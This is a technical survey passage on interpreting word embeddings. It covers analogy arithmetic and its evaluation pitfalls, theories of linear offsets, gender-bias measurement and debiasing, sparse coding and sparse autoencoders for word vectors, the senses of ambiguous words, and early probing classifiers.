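Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that the arithmetic is less mysterious than it looks. The dot product of a candidate word x with king − man + woman is the sum of its dot products with the three words, with a minus sign for "man". Since all the word vectors have length 1, the method picks the x with the largest value of

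cos(x, king) − cos(x, man) + cos(x, woman).

In other words, it looks for a word that is similar to "king" and "woman" but not to "man".

Written this way, the formula can let one large similarity outweigh the other two. Levy and Goldberg's example is "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?" In their count vectors, "Iraq" has cosines of 0.206 with "Baghdad", 0.049 with "England" and 0.038 with "London". Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives a score of 0.217. "Mosul", an Iraqi city, has cosines of 0.244, 0.031 and 0.031, and scores higher, at 0.244, because it is so similar to "Baghdad". "Iraq" is more similar to "England", as both are countries, but the difference is too small to change the result. Levy and Goldberg therefore multiplied the two wanted similarities and divided by the unwanted one, after adding 0.001 to it to avoid dividing by zero. "Iraq" then scores 0.259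 and "Mosul" 0.236.

They tried both formulas on skip-gram vectors and on count vectors. The count vectors were again rows of a PMI table without its negative values, this time with a separate column for each context word at each position in the window. The scores on the standard test set were:

| Vectors | Adding similarities | Multiplying similarities |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 62.7% | 66.7% |
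| Count vectors | 45.1% | 68.2% |

So the analogies do not depend on a neural network or on compression. The relations still hold, but this implies that an explanation of them should start from the statistics of text.

Levy and Goldberg also tested the direction of the offset alone. This version picks the word x for which x − king is most nearly parallel to woman − man, however far x is from "king". Skip-gram's accuracy on the standard set fell from 62.7 to 14.5 per cent. They explain that such a search is likely to find something female but not necessarily something royal. When the test supplied a short list of related candidates, direction alone scored 44.8 per cent, against 38.5 for the usual formula. The offset therefore carries information about the relation, but in a search of the whole vocabulary the method also needs the answer to be near the starting word.

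### Why offsets work

The ratios behind GloVe provide a partial explanation. Suppose that for every context word c,

P(c | king) / P(c | queen) = P(c | man) / P(c | woman),

where P(c | king) is the probability of finding c near "king". The PMI of a word w and a context c is the logarithm of P(c | w)/P(c). When we subtract the PMI row of "queen" from that of "king", P(c) cancels and leaves the logarithm of the left-hand ratio. Subtracting "woman" from "man" leaves the logarithm of the right-hand one. The two differences are equal in every column, so the four rows are the corners of an exact parallelogram. But this doesn't explain why the ratios should match, or whether the parallelogram survives when we compress the table to a few hundred dimensions.

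Arora and colleagues (2016), in *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings*, answered with a model of how text is generated. A point moves slowly through the latent space, and at each step the model adds a word to the text. Words whose vectors lie in a similar direction to the point are more likely to be chosen, so words with similar vectors tend to occur together. If the word vectors are also spread evenly in all directions, the model implies that the dot product of two word vectors follows the words' PMI, and that compression reduces deviations from the ratio rule.

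Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, object to the assumption of an even spread. It implies that every dimension of the latent space contributes equally to the PMI table, but in real text the contributions vary widely. The dimensions that contribute most also tend to correspond to recognisable meanings, which the random walk does not explain.

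They instead assume that a word is a bundle of attributes, each of which it either has or lacks. Each attribute independently affects how often two words occur together, raising the frequency by some factor when the words agree on it and lowering it when they disagree. These factors multiply, so PMI, which is a logarithm, is a sum with one term per attribute.

We can work this out for two attributes, royal and female, and four words. Assume that all four words are equally common. Let agreement on royal multiply the chance of co-occurrence by 1.6 and disagreement by 0.4, and let the factors for female be 1.2 and 0.8. "King" and "queen" agree on royal and disagree on female, so they occur together 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 times as often as by chance, and their PMI is ln 1.28 = 0.247. The full PMI table is:

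| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **man** | 0.652 | 0.247 | −0.734 | −1.139 |
| **woman** | 0.247 | 0.652 | −1.139 | −0.734 |
| **king** | −0.734 | −1.139 | 0.652 | 0.247 |
| **queen** | −1.139 | −0.734 | 0.247 | 0.652 |

In the first column, king − man + woman is −0.734 − 0.652 + 0.247 = −1.139, which is the entry for "queen". The same holds in the other three columns. Without the logarithm, the equality fails, because the sum in the first column would be 0.48 − 1.92 + 1.28 = −0.16, while the entry for "queen" would be 0.32.

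Two numbers per word are enough to reproduce this table. The first is +0.83 if the word is royal and −0.83 if not, and the second is +0.45 if it is female and −0.45 if not. "King" becomes (0.83, −0.45) and "queen" (0.83, 0.45). Their dot product is about 0.49, and subtracting 0.24 gives their PMI. The same constant works for every pair, and bias terms like GloVe's could account for it. Each attribute has its own concept direction, at right angles to the other. Royalty has the larger numbers because it affects co-occurrence more. With only one dimension, we would keep royalty, and "king" and "queen" would have the same vector. This is why analogies improve as dimensions are added, up to the number of attributes.

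The parallelogram remains exact for any number of attributes, whatever their strengths, even if few words have them. The model also works without a word for every combination of attributes. In a simulation with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept a random 15 per cent of the possible words and added noise, and the analogies still worked well.

They also built vectors from the co-occurrence counts of 10,000 words in Wikipedia and tested them on the standard analogy questions. As the model predicts, vectors built from the logarithm of the table were more accurate than vectors built from the table itself, and their accuracy levelled off as dimensions were added.

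The model also explains why analogies survive the removal of every sentence that contains both members of a pair, such as "king" and "queen", as Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) had found. With eight attributes, there are 256 possible words and 65,536 cells in the table. Each word has one partner that differs from it only in being female or not, so removing the sentences that contain both changes only 256 cells, or 0.4 per cent. The remaining cells still record how often "king" and "queen" occur with every other word, which also depends on the attribute. When Korchinski and colleagues blanked out the corresponding cells of the Wikipedia table, accuracy hardly fell.

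These tests support the model less strongly than one might expect from their number, because researchers already knew of all these effects and Korchinski and colleagues designed the model to explain them. The model shows that independent attributes would be enough to produce concept directions. Real words fit this assumption less neatly, since "bank" has several meanings and some attributes apply only to words that have certain other attributes, as the paper acknowledges. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022) derives the parallelogram differently, with error terms for words whose co-occurrence statistics fit the pattern imperfectly. These terms explain why some parallelograms are worse than others, but not why the offset method has to exclude the words in the question from its possible answers.

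### What the analogy score measures

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tried the method without excluding the question's own words from the possible answers. For questions of the form king − man + woman, the nearest word was the starting word ("king") in 93 per cent of cases and the added word ("woman") in another 5 per cent. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, repeated the test on word2vec's published Google News vectors. Accuracy fell from 74 to 21 per cent when the question's words were allowed as answers, and from 75 to 47 per cent with Levy and Goldberg's multiplication method.

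*Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) splits the score into parts, which makes it possible to see how bad this is. For vectors of length 1, the score of "queen" minus the score of "king" equals

(queen − king)·(woman − man) − ½|queen − king|².

The first term measures how well the two offsets agree, and the second penalizes the distance between "king" and "queen". If the offsets are equally long, the method returns "queen" only when the cosine between them is above 0.5 (an angle of less than 60 degrees). Two random directions in 300 dimensions nearly always have a cosine between −0.12 and 0.12, so offsets with a cosine of 0.3 would be much more similar than expected by chance, but the method would still return "king". The failure therefore shows that offsets in real embeddings are usually far from parallel, but it doesn't rule out a shared direction.

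Skipping the question's words creates another problem. If "king" is not allowed, its nearest neighbour may win, and that neighbour may happen to be the right answer. Linzen measured this by leaving out parts of the formula. He used skip-gram vectors trained with three sizes of context window, and his results imply these overall accuracies:

| Words on each side | Full method | Without "man" | Nearest neighbour of "king" |
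|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

For plurals, with the five-word window, choosing the nearest neighbour of the singular gave the right answer 70 per cent of the time, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it did so 45 per cent of the time. A good score on plurals mostly shows that "banana" and "bananas" have similar vectors. If only the offset mattered, reversing the questions would not change accuracy, but accuracy on American cities fell from 69 to 17 per cent when the method had to find the city from the state. That comparison is partly unfair because a state has many cities, but reversing the questions about well-known capitals also lowered accuracy, from 90 to 53 per cent, although each country has only one capital.

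The full method beat Linzen's baselines in every category, and more than half of its accuracy remains after subtracting the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour baseline. Of the three sets of vectors, the one with the two-word window had the lowest overall score but the largest gain over the baselines, so it provides the best evidence for consistent offsets.

Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, used a broader test with 40 relations and 98,000 questions. GloVe vectors got about 59 per cent right for inflections such as "follow" and "followed", 26 per cent for encyclopedic facts, and 8 per cent for derived words such as "home" and "homeless". Accuracy fell as the distance between the starting word and the answer grew. The skipping rule also made some questions impossible. For example, the method cannot correctly answer "snow is to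 white as sugar is to what?" because "white" is already in the question.

They also tested whether a single relation is regular by using ten different example pairs to get from "marry" to "remarry". The pair "apply" and "reapply" gave the right answer. "Acquire" and "reacquire" gave "fiancée", "tell" and "retell" gave "betrothed", and the other seven gave "eloped", "marries" or "marrying". The distance from "marry" to "remarry" was the same each time, so the differences must come from the example pairs' offsets. Rogers and colleagues doubt that a perfect collection of text would fix this, because people have no reason to use "again" equally often with every verb.

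A classifier can recover some of the information that the offset method misses. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) trained one on several examples of the target class, such as "sister", "wife" and "woman", and then looked for a word close to "king" that the classifier accepted. Rogers and colleagues found that this was much more accurate than the offset method, and just as accurate when the question's words were allowed as answers. So a low analogy score does not mean the information is missing from the vectors. However, the classifier needs a coherent class of answers, which a relation such as synonymy does not provide.

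According to *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), analogies are still a popular way to demonstrate that embeddings encode more than similarity. Analogy scores support this if one compares them with Linzen's baselines. They are much weaker evidence that a model makes a particular association, though people have often used them to make such claims about gender.

### The gender direction

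Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used the offset idea to find and remove stereotypes in the Google News vectors. They took ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", and computed a gender direction that accounts for most of the variation within the pairs. If g is a vector of length 1 in this direction, the dot product w·g measures how far a word with vector w leans towards one gender. Words such as "queen" should lean because gender is part of their meaning, but "nurse" and "homemaker" also leaned female, and "philosopher" and "captain" leaned male.

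The removal has two steps. They first replaced the vector w of every word that should be neutral with w − (w·g)g, which has no component along g, and scaled the result back to length 1. They then adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that both words are equally far from every neutral word, including "babysit". To check the result, they generated analogies of the form "he is to x as she is to y" and had crowd workers judge them. The workers received examples of stereotypes, such as doctor and nurse for man and woman, and of appropriate analogies, such as king and queen. The share of the top 150 analogies that a majority judged to be stereotypes fell from 19 per cent to 6 per cent after the procedure.

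Nissim and colleagues showed that the analogies that made this work famous are poor evidence. With the usual code, "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" returns "gynecologist", and the version with "he" and "she" returns "nurse". The code excludes words that are in the question, so it cannot return "doctor", which is arguably the unbiased answer. When Nissim and colleagues allowed those words, both questions returned "doctor", and "computer programmer" replaced "homemaker" in the example from the title. This doesn't prove that the vectors are neutral, because by the inequality above, the code would then usually return the starting word whatever the offset is. Choosing which answers to report can also mislead. Manzini and colleagues (2019) accidentally reversed an analogy about race and still found an answer in the list that seemed to confirm the stereotype they expected.

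Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) measured associations without analogies in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They adapted a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair words, using cosines in place of reaction times. They scored each word by its average cosine with a list of female terms minus its average cosine with a list of male terms. To compare two groups of words, such as names of flowers and of insects, they divided the difference between the groups' average scores by the standard deviation of the scores for all the words. They then checked how often randomly regrouping the words gave a difference at least as large. The method doesn't exclude any words, and it gives a graded result.

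GloVe vectors reproduced a range of known human associations, from the harmless (flowers as more pleasant than insects) to the harmful (European American names as more pleasant than African American ones). Across 50 occupations, the strength of each occupation name's association with female terms correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in that occupation who were women. The gender component of a word like "nurse" is therefore partly accurate information about society, which makes it harder to decide what a debiasing method should remove.

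Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that the removal was mostly cosmetic. They took the 500 words that had leaned most female and the 500 that had leaned most male, excluding words with gender in their meaning, and clustered the processed vectors into two groups without using labels. The clusters matched the original leanings for 92.5 per cent of the words, compared with 99.9 per cent before the removal. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 processed words, and it predicted the original leaning correctly for 89 per cent of unseen words, compared with 98 per cent before.

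For example, suppose each word's vector has two numbers. The first is the word's position along the gender direction, and the second is high for jobs that involve caring for people. "Nurse" is (0.6, 0.8), "nanny" is (0.8, 0.6), "mechanic" is (−0.6, −0.8) and "engineer" is (−0.8, −0.6). Setting the first number to zero removes the gender direction, but the second still separates "nurse" and "nanny" from "mechanic" and "engineer". In the real vectors, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he" after this step, but it remained close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", which had also been closer to "she".

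Whether this counts as gender bias is debatable. In the example, the second number measures a kind of work, and keeping that information also keeps whatever correlates with it. Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the component they targeted and reduced the number of stereotyped analogies. But Gonen and Goldberg showed that the vectors still contain gender information. A program that sorts job applications, for example, could still treat the two groups of words differently without using the gender direction.

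The same problem affects experiments that test whether a model uses a concept. If removing a concept's direction doesn't change the model's output, the model may not use the concept, or it may still get the concept from other directions that correlate with the removed one. For this reason, later methods for erasing concepts from language models are designed to prevent every linear classifier from detecting the concept, instead of removing one direction chosen in advance.

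## Sparse dictionaries for word vectors, 2012–2018

Bolukbasi and colleagues had to supply ten pairs of gendered words to find a gender direction, so their method works only for concepts that someone has already thought of. Between 2012 and 2018, several groups tried to split word vectors into meaningful parts without choosing the concepts beforehand. A single coordinate of a word vector usually has no meaning that a person can recognize, so the simplest approach, reading the numbers one by one, does not work well.

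### Why single coordinates mean little

In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) took the coordinates in which "mathematics" has its largest values and listed the words that rank highest in each. One of the lists for word2vec was "leukemia, enterprises, wingspan, info, booker". One for GloVe included "robes", "aviation" and "dioceses".

This happens because the training objectives depend on the word and context vectors only through their dot products, and rotating the whole space leaves every dot product unchanged. In the model with two attributes, "king" was (0.83, −0.45) and "queen" was (0.83, 0.45), where the first number encoded royal and the second female. If we rotate the space by 45 degrees, "king" becomes (0.91, 0.27) and "queen" becomes (0.27, 0.91). Their dot product is still 0.49, but each number now depends on both royalty and gender. The first number, for example,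 is 0.91 for "king", 0.27 for "queen", −0.27 for "man" and −0.91 for "woman".

Training starts from random numbers, and nothing in it favors one rotation of the vectors over another. Zobnin (2017) showed in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* that if two training runs produce nearly the same cosines, their vectors generally differ by little more than a rotation (or a reflection). The meaning of a given coordinate, such as the 17th, could therefore change when the vectors are trained again.

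One remedy is to choose a better rotation. Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, borrowed a method that psychologists use to interpret questionnaires. The method finds a rotation that leaves each word, and each coordinate, with only a few large values. After rotation, the top words in one skip-gram coordinate were "twitter, facebook, youtube, myspace, internet". The rotation did not change the cosines between words. But a rotated 300-dimensional space still has only 300 coordinates, and a language has many more concepts than that.

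### Sparse coding

Sparse coding removes this limit. It writes each word vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set, the dictionary. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, applied it to existing word vectors. If x_w is the vector of word w, d_j is the j-th direction in the dictionary and the code a_wj is the amount of d_j in the word, they looked for the directions and codes that minimise

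Σ_w ( |x_w − Σ_j a_wj d_j|² + λ Σ_j |a_wj| ).

The first term, the reconstruction error, measures how far the sum of directions is from the original vector. The second term penalizes the size of the codes, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Faruqui and colleagues also added a small penalty on the length of the directions. Without it, making the directions longer and the codes smaller could avoid the penalty on the codes.

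A dictionary is "overcomplete" if it has more directions than the space has dimensions. The same vector can then be written in many ways, and the penalty determines which one is chosen. Suppose a two-dimensional space has the three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and a word has the vector (3, 4). We can write it exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, with codes that add up to 7, or as 5 times the third. With λ = 1, the best solution uses only the third direction, with a code of 4.5. The code is slightly below 5 because lowering it reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. The same trade-off sets a direction's code to exactly zero when using that direction would reduce the error by less than it adds to the penalty.

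Neither the directions nor the codes are known at the start, so the usual procedure alternates between them:

1. Start with a random dictionary.
2. Keep the dictionary fixed and find the best codes for each word.
3. Keep the codes fixed and move the directions to reduce the reconstruction error.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the total stops falling.

Faruqui and colleagues instead updated both the dictionary and the sparse codes in small gradient steps, but the objective is the same. It can have several local minima, so different starting points may lead to different dictionaries.

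Sparse coding also deals with the rotation problem. If we rotate all the word vectors, we can rotate the dictionary too, and the same codes fit equally well. The codes therefore depend on where the words lie relative to one another, not on the arbitrary axes.

### Three sparse methods

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell introduced non-negative sparse embeddings in 2012. They factored a table of co-occurrence statistics directly and allowed no negative codes. Subramanian and colleagues justify this restriction with psychological studies in which people list a few properties that a thing has and rarely any that it lacks. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its bridges, but not the absence of the Statue of Liberty.

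Faruqui and colleagues started from trained word vectors, so their method needs no access to the original text. They turned 300-number GloVe and skip-gram vectors into vectors of 3,000 numbers, of which 91 per cent were zero for GloVe and 92 per cent for skip-gram. An average word in GloVe still has about 270 non-zero numbers, only slightly fewer than the original 300. That is sparse relative to the size of the dictionary, but far longer than the list of properties a person would give.

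The sparse vectors averaged 75.2 over seven language tasks and four kinds of starting vectors, compared with 71.0 for the originals. Another version allowed only non-negative codes and replaced every non-zero code with 1, which raised the average by another 0.6 points. For these tasks, which directions a word uses evidently mattered more than how much of each it uses. But the classifiers also had about ten times as many inputs with the sparse vectors, which may explain part of the gain over the originals.

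Subramanian and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reproduce its input through a hidden layer in which few units are active. Their network took a word vector of 300 numbers, computed the activations of 1,000 hidden units, clipped them to between 0 and 1, and reconstructed the word vector from them. The activations are the codes, and the weights from each hidden unit to the output form that unit's direction. The trained network can code a new vector in one pass, while sparse coding has to solve a new minimisation problem for each one.

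The network's training objective added two penalties to the reconstruction error. The first applied when a unit's average activation over all words exceeded 0.15. Limiting the average does not ensure sparsity, because a unit that is half active for four words has the same average as one that is fully active for two of them and inactive for the others. The second penalty therefore pushed each activation z towards 0 or 1 by adding z(1 − z), which is zero at both values and largest at 0.5.

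### The word-intrusion test

Researchers tested whether such coordinates mean anything to people with a method that Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) developed in *Reading Tea Leaves* for topic models, which sort the words of a text collection into themes. For word vectors, the experimenter takes the four words with the highest values in a coordinate and adds an intruder, a word that ranks in the bottom half of that coordinate but in the top 10 per cent of another. A person sees the five words in random order and has to pick out the intruder, with a 20 per cent chance of guessing correctly. In one question from Faruqui and colleagues, the words were "naval", "industrial", "technological", "marine" and the intruder, "identity".

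In Faruqui and colleagues' experiment, three judges averaged 57 per cent on the original vectors and 71 per cent on the sparse ones. Subramanian and colleagues ran a larger test with paid online workers, using 300 coordinates for each set of vectors and taking the majority answer of three workers. Their results were:

| Coordinates from | Starting from GloVe | Starting from word2vec |
|---|---|---|
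| Original vectors | 23% | 26% |
| Faruqui and colleagues' method | 28% | 42% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 68% | 75% |

The workers' answers about the original GloVe coordinates were about as accurate as guessing. All three workers agreed on 47 per cent of the questions about the autoencoder's GloVe coordinates and on 22 per cent of those about the originals.

Faruqui and colleagues' method did much worse here than in their own experiment. They had tested only the 25 coordinates with the highest variance from each set of vectors, while Subramanian and colleagues sampled theirs at random, which probably explains some of the difference. Subramanian and colleagues also used a dictionary of 1,000 directions for this method instead of 3,000. Park and colleagues did use 3,000, but replaced the human judges with a formula that compares the intruder's distance from the top words with the distances among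 the top words. Faruqui and colleagues' vectors scored 1.09 on this measure, below both the original skip-gram vectors (1.26) and the best rotation (1.60). Whether sparse coding makes coordinates easier to read therefore depends a good deal on the version of the method and on the test.

The autoencoder's lead is too large to be an accident of sampling, but it is partly a result of tuning. Subramanian and colleagues chose their settings to maximise an automatic measure of coherence that is known to correlate with human judgements, while Faruqui and colleagues had tuned theirs on word similarity. High intrusion scores are also easy to get if the vectors don't have to be useful for anything else. With 2,000 or more hidden units, the coordinates became more readable, but the vectors did much worse on other tasks. In the extreme case, every word would have its own coordinate, and the coordinates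 would be perfectly clear but carry no information about how words are related. And since the test checks only the top-ranked words for each coordinate, a coordinate can pass even if its values for thousands of other words follow no recognisable pattern.

### The senses of an ambiguous word

*Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2018) gave a reason to expect that word vectors are sums of a few parts. The paper concerns words with several senses, such as "tie", which can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of tying. Word2vec and GloVe give such a word a single vector, which might seem to make its separate senses impossible to recover.

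The argument starts from an amended random-walk model of text. In this model, we can predict a word's vector by averaging the vectors of the words around it, over all its occurrences, and then applying a linear transformation that is the same for every word. Arora and colleagues fitted the transformation on two-thirds of the vocabulary and tested it on the rest. The predicted vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the real GloVe vectors, compared with 0.58 for the plain averages.

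Now suppose "tie" occurs 100 times, 60 times as clothing and 40 times as a drawn match. The average over all 100 contexts is 0.6 times the average over the clothing contexts plus 0.4 times the average over the match contexts. A linear transformation preserves such weighted sums, so

tie ≈ 0.6 · tie₁ + 0.4 · tie₂,

where tie₁ is the vector the clothing sense would have if someone had replaced "tie" with a new word in those 60 places, and tie₂ is the same for the match. If tie₁ is (1, 0) and tie₂ is (0, 1), "tie" is (0.6, 0.4). Its cosine is 0.83 with the first sense and 0.55 with the second, so the less common sense is still clearly present.

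Arora and colleagues tested this by creating ambiguous words. They picked random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with a single invented word throughout Wikipedia, and trained vectors for the invented words. With 1,000 pairs, the average cosine between the trained GloVe vectors and the predicted sums was 0.91. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90 per cent of the vocabulary, it was 0.77. These results are good, but they somewhat overstate the accuracy of the prediction, because words picked at random often differ greatly in frequency, and the predicted sum is then close to the vector of the more common word regardless of the other word.

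Knowing that the vector for "tie" is a sum doesn't tell us what its parts are, because a vector can be split in infinitely many ways. We can identify the parts by using the other words in the vocabulary. The clothing sense of "tie" occurs in the same contexts as "shoe" and "jacket", so one direction could serve all three. Arora and colleagues therefore ran sparse coding on the whole vocabulary, using 300-dimensional vectors and about 2,000 directions. They allowed each word at most five nonzero codes instead of penalising the codes. Because there were far fewer directions than words, a direction was useful only if many words shared it.

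The five directions for "tie" were:

| Words nearest to the direction | A plausible reading |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat | the piece of clothing |
| season, teams, winning | sports competitions |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser | the drawn match |
| wires, cables, wiring | something that fastens, perhaps |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo | none |

Two of the three senses of "tie" are easy to recognise, but the act of tying appears at best indirectly, through the wires and cables. The direction near opera singers is a mistake. Arora and colleagues say that the last one or two directions are often wrong, and a fixed limit of five directions per word makes this likely for words with fewer senses. The dictionary did recover several unrelated senses of "spring", with one direction near "brakes" and "suspension", another near "flower" and "lilies", and a third near "creek" and "brook".

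Arora and colleagues arrived at 2,000 directions by running the procedure several times from different random starts. A large share of the directions in one run had a close match in another, and merging two dictionaries and removing the duplicates gave one of about the same size. This is better evidence that the directions reflect something in the vectors than a list of sensible-looking words would be. They discarded about 100 directions that looked meaningless. Researchers are still studying how far such directions recur. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) reported substantial overlap between dictionaries of very different sizes for modern embedding models.

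To compare the program with people, Arora and colleagues devised a test they called a police line-up. It used 200 ambiguous words and their 704 senses, taken from the dictionary database WordNet, and described each sense by eight related words. One sense of "bat", for example, was "navigate nocturnal mouse wing cave sonic fly dark". The program received a word and 20 senses, most of them belonging to other words, and had to pick the true ones. When it picked four, 65 per cent of its choices were right and it found 75 per cent of the true senses. Since a word had 3.5 true senses on average, random choices would have been right about 18 per cent of the time. Graduate students who were not native speakers, but had used or studied English for seven to ten years, did about as well as the program.

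The program scored each candidate using both the dictionary and the candidate's similarity to the word's original vector, because Arora and colleagues found the dictionary's 2,000 directions too coarse to represent all the senses in WordNet. The result shows that one can recover much about a word's senses from its vector, but it does not show how much the sparse directions contributed.

### Directions without a computation

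By 2018, people could name many directions that a program had found without labels, but they could hardly tell from word vectors whether anything used those directions. A sparse dictionary redescribes vectors that are already trained and, as with LSA, no later step could use the clothing part of "tie" and ignore the rest.

Subramanian and colleagues argued that readable coordinates help explain predictions, because each weight in a classifier trained on them applies to a concept a person can name. These weights do help explain the new classifier's predictions, but they give no information about the program that produced the word vectors.

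In a transformer, by contrast, an experimenter can remove a dictionary direction while the model runs and measure the effect on its output. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They found that removing some directions changed how certain the model's next-word predictions were.

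## The first probing classifiers, 2015–2019

In a probing experiment, the researcher chooses a concept and trains a classifier, called a probe, to predict it from a model's internal representations, whereas a sparse dictionary yields directions that people then have to interpret. Between 2015 and 2019, researchers probed word vectors, translation systems and finally BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, and found that all of them encoded a good deal of grammatical information. Most took a probe's high accuracy as a sign that the model had learned the concept, and few tested whether the model used it.

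### A probing experiment step by step

Suppose we want to know whether a language model distinguishes the parts of speech. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) uses f for the model, x for a text and f_l(x) for the model's activation at layer l. The probe g has to predict the property z, here the part of speech, from f_l(x).

1. Freeze f, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run f on some thousands of sentences and save f_l(x) at every word. "The old bank closed" gives four vectors.
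3. Attach the right label to each vector, in this case determiner, adjective, noun and verb. The labels usually come from a treebank, a collection of sentences whose grammar linguists have marked by hand.
4. Train g on the pairs of vectors and labels. A linear probe computes one weighted sum for each part of speech and picks the part of speech with the largest sum. With 17 parts of speech and 1,000 numbers per vector, it has 17,000 weights and 17 constants.
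5. Measure how often g is right on sentences it was not trained on.
6. Compare the result with baselines.

The last step, comparing the probe's score with baselines, is easy to neglect. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. For parts of speech in English it would be low, because giving every word its most frequent part of speech is right for roughly nine words in ten, without any model. Researchers can also get useful baselines by training the same probe on simpler vectors or on a copy of the network with random weights. Some researchers also estimate an upper bound, for instance from human performance or from a system built for the task.

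The procedure has hardly changed since. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes it in the same way and points out a problem that has also remained. Because the probe is trained on the right answers, it may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model has learned.

### Static word vectors

Belinkov traces the method to two papers from 2015, both about static word vectors. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, compared six kinds of vectors, including skip-gram, CBOW and GloVe, in seven languages, including Basque and Swedish. A linear probe predicted properties such as a word's part of speech, case, gender or tense from its vector alone. With skip-gram vectors, it predicted the part of speech correctly 94.4 per cent of the time.

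A classifier that sees only a word's static vector must give that word the same label in every sentence, even though "put" is sometimes present tense and sometimes past. Köhn therefore estimated the highest possible accuracy by giving each word its most frequent label. The better vectors came close to this ceiling on all the tasks. GloVe's accuracy averaged about ten percentage points below skip-gram's, although Pennington and colleagues had found that GloVe did better on analogies.

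Köhn chose a linear probe because its accuracy is evidence of how the vectors are arranged in the space. If such a probe classifies two vectors as nouns, it also classifies every point on the line between them as a noun. So if the accuracy is high, most nouns lie in a single region without holes or dents. High accuracy would mean little for a small vocabulary, because a linear classifier in 200 dimensions can split almost any 201 points into any two groups. But a treebank contains many thousands of different words, too many for a linear probe of this size to memorise.

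Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, looked for facts about the world in word vectors. They took word2vec vectors of 1,000 numbers for 260 countries and trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, to predict each of 954 attributes from the database Freebase. Some attributes were yes-or-no, such as World Bank membership, and others were numerical, such as the 2010 fertility rate. The training set contained only about 156 countries. With 1,000 weights per attribute, the probe could have fitted almost any labels for those countries, so only its predictions for the held-out countries can show whether the vectors encode the attributes.

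On the held-back countries, the probe got 90 per cent of the yes-or-no attributes right, compared with 86 per cent for always choosing the more common answer. A model that received the Freebase attributes as input, and only had to copy them, scored 96 per cent. For numerical attributes, Gupta and colleagues measured how far each prediction would move a country from its true position in a ranking of all the countries. The probe was off by 22 per cent of the length of the ranking, compared with 35 per cent for always guessing the mean.

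Two attributes help check what the probe could be picking up. It predicted international calling codes well, but the vectors only need to encode location for this, because codes that start with 2 are mostly African and codes that start with 3 belong to southern and eastern Europe. The probe did slightly worse than the baseline on the numeric country codes of the standards body ISO, which follow roughly alphabetical order. A country's place in the alphabet hardly affects how people write about it.

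### Whole sentences

In neural translation systems of the time, a recurrent network called the encoder turned each sentence into vectors, and a decoder produced the translation from them. These systems were trained without explicit information about grammar. In *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?* (2016), Shi, Padhi and Knight tested how much grammar they had learned anyway. They froze the encoder of an English-to-French system and trained a logistic regression on its vectors to tell active sentences from passive ones. The classifier was 92.8 per cent accurate, compared with 82.8 per cent for always answering "active".

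They also probed a network of the same type that had been trained to reproduce English sentences instead of translating them. The probe scored 82.7 per cent, no better than always giving the same answer. A network can copy a sentence without analysing it, but to translate one into French it has to get the verb right. Since the task is the main difference between the two networks, the comparison is indirect evidence that the translation network used the information. Few later probing studies had such an informative comparison.

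Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, studied simpler properties. They compared sentence vectors made by averaging the skip-gram vectors of the words with those made by an autoencoder. The autoencoder consisted of two LSTMs (recurrent networks with gates that control what they keep in memory), an encoder that compresses the sentence into a vector and a decoder trained to reproduce the sentence from it. They trained probes with one hidden layer to predict the sentence's length, whether it contains a given word, and which of two given words comes first.

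In the task about words, if the words that don't occur in a sentence had come from the whole vocabulary, a probe could have memorised which words tend to be right answers and ignored the sentence. To prevent this, Adi and colleagues chose as wrong answers only words that were right answers for some other sentence.

Classifiers predicted sentence length, in eight classes, from the autoencoder's vectors with 82 to 87 per cent accuracy. When each vector had 1,000 numbers, they predicted word order with 91 per cent accuracy. From averaged word vectors, they reached 45 to 65 per cent on length, where always choosing the most common class scores 20, and 70 per cent on order, where guessing scores 50. These scores for the averages were much higher than expected, since an average contains no count of its words and is the same for every order.

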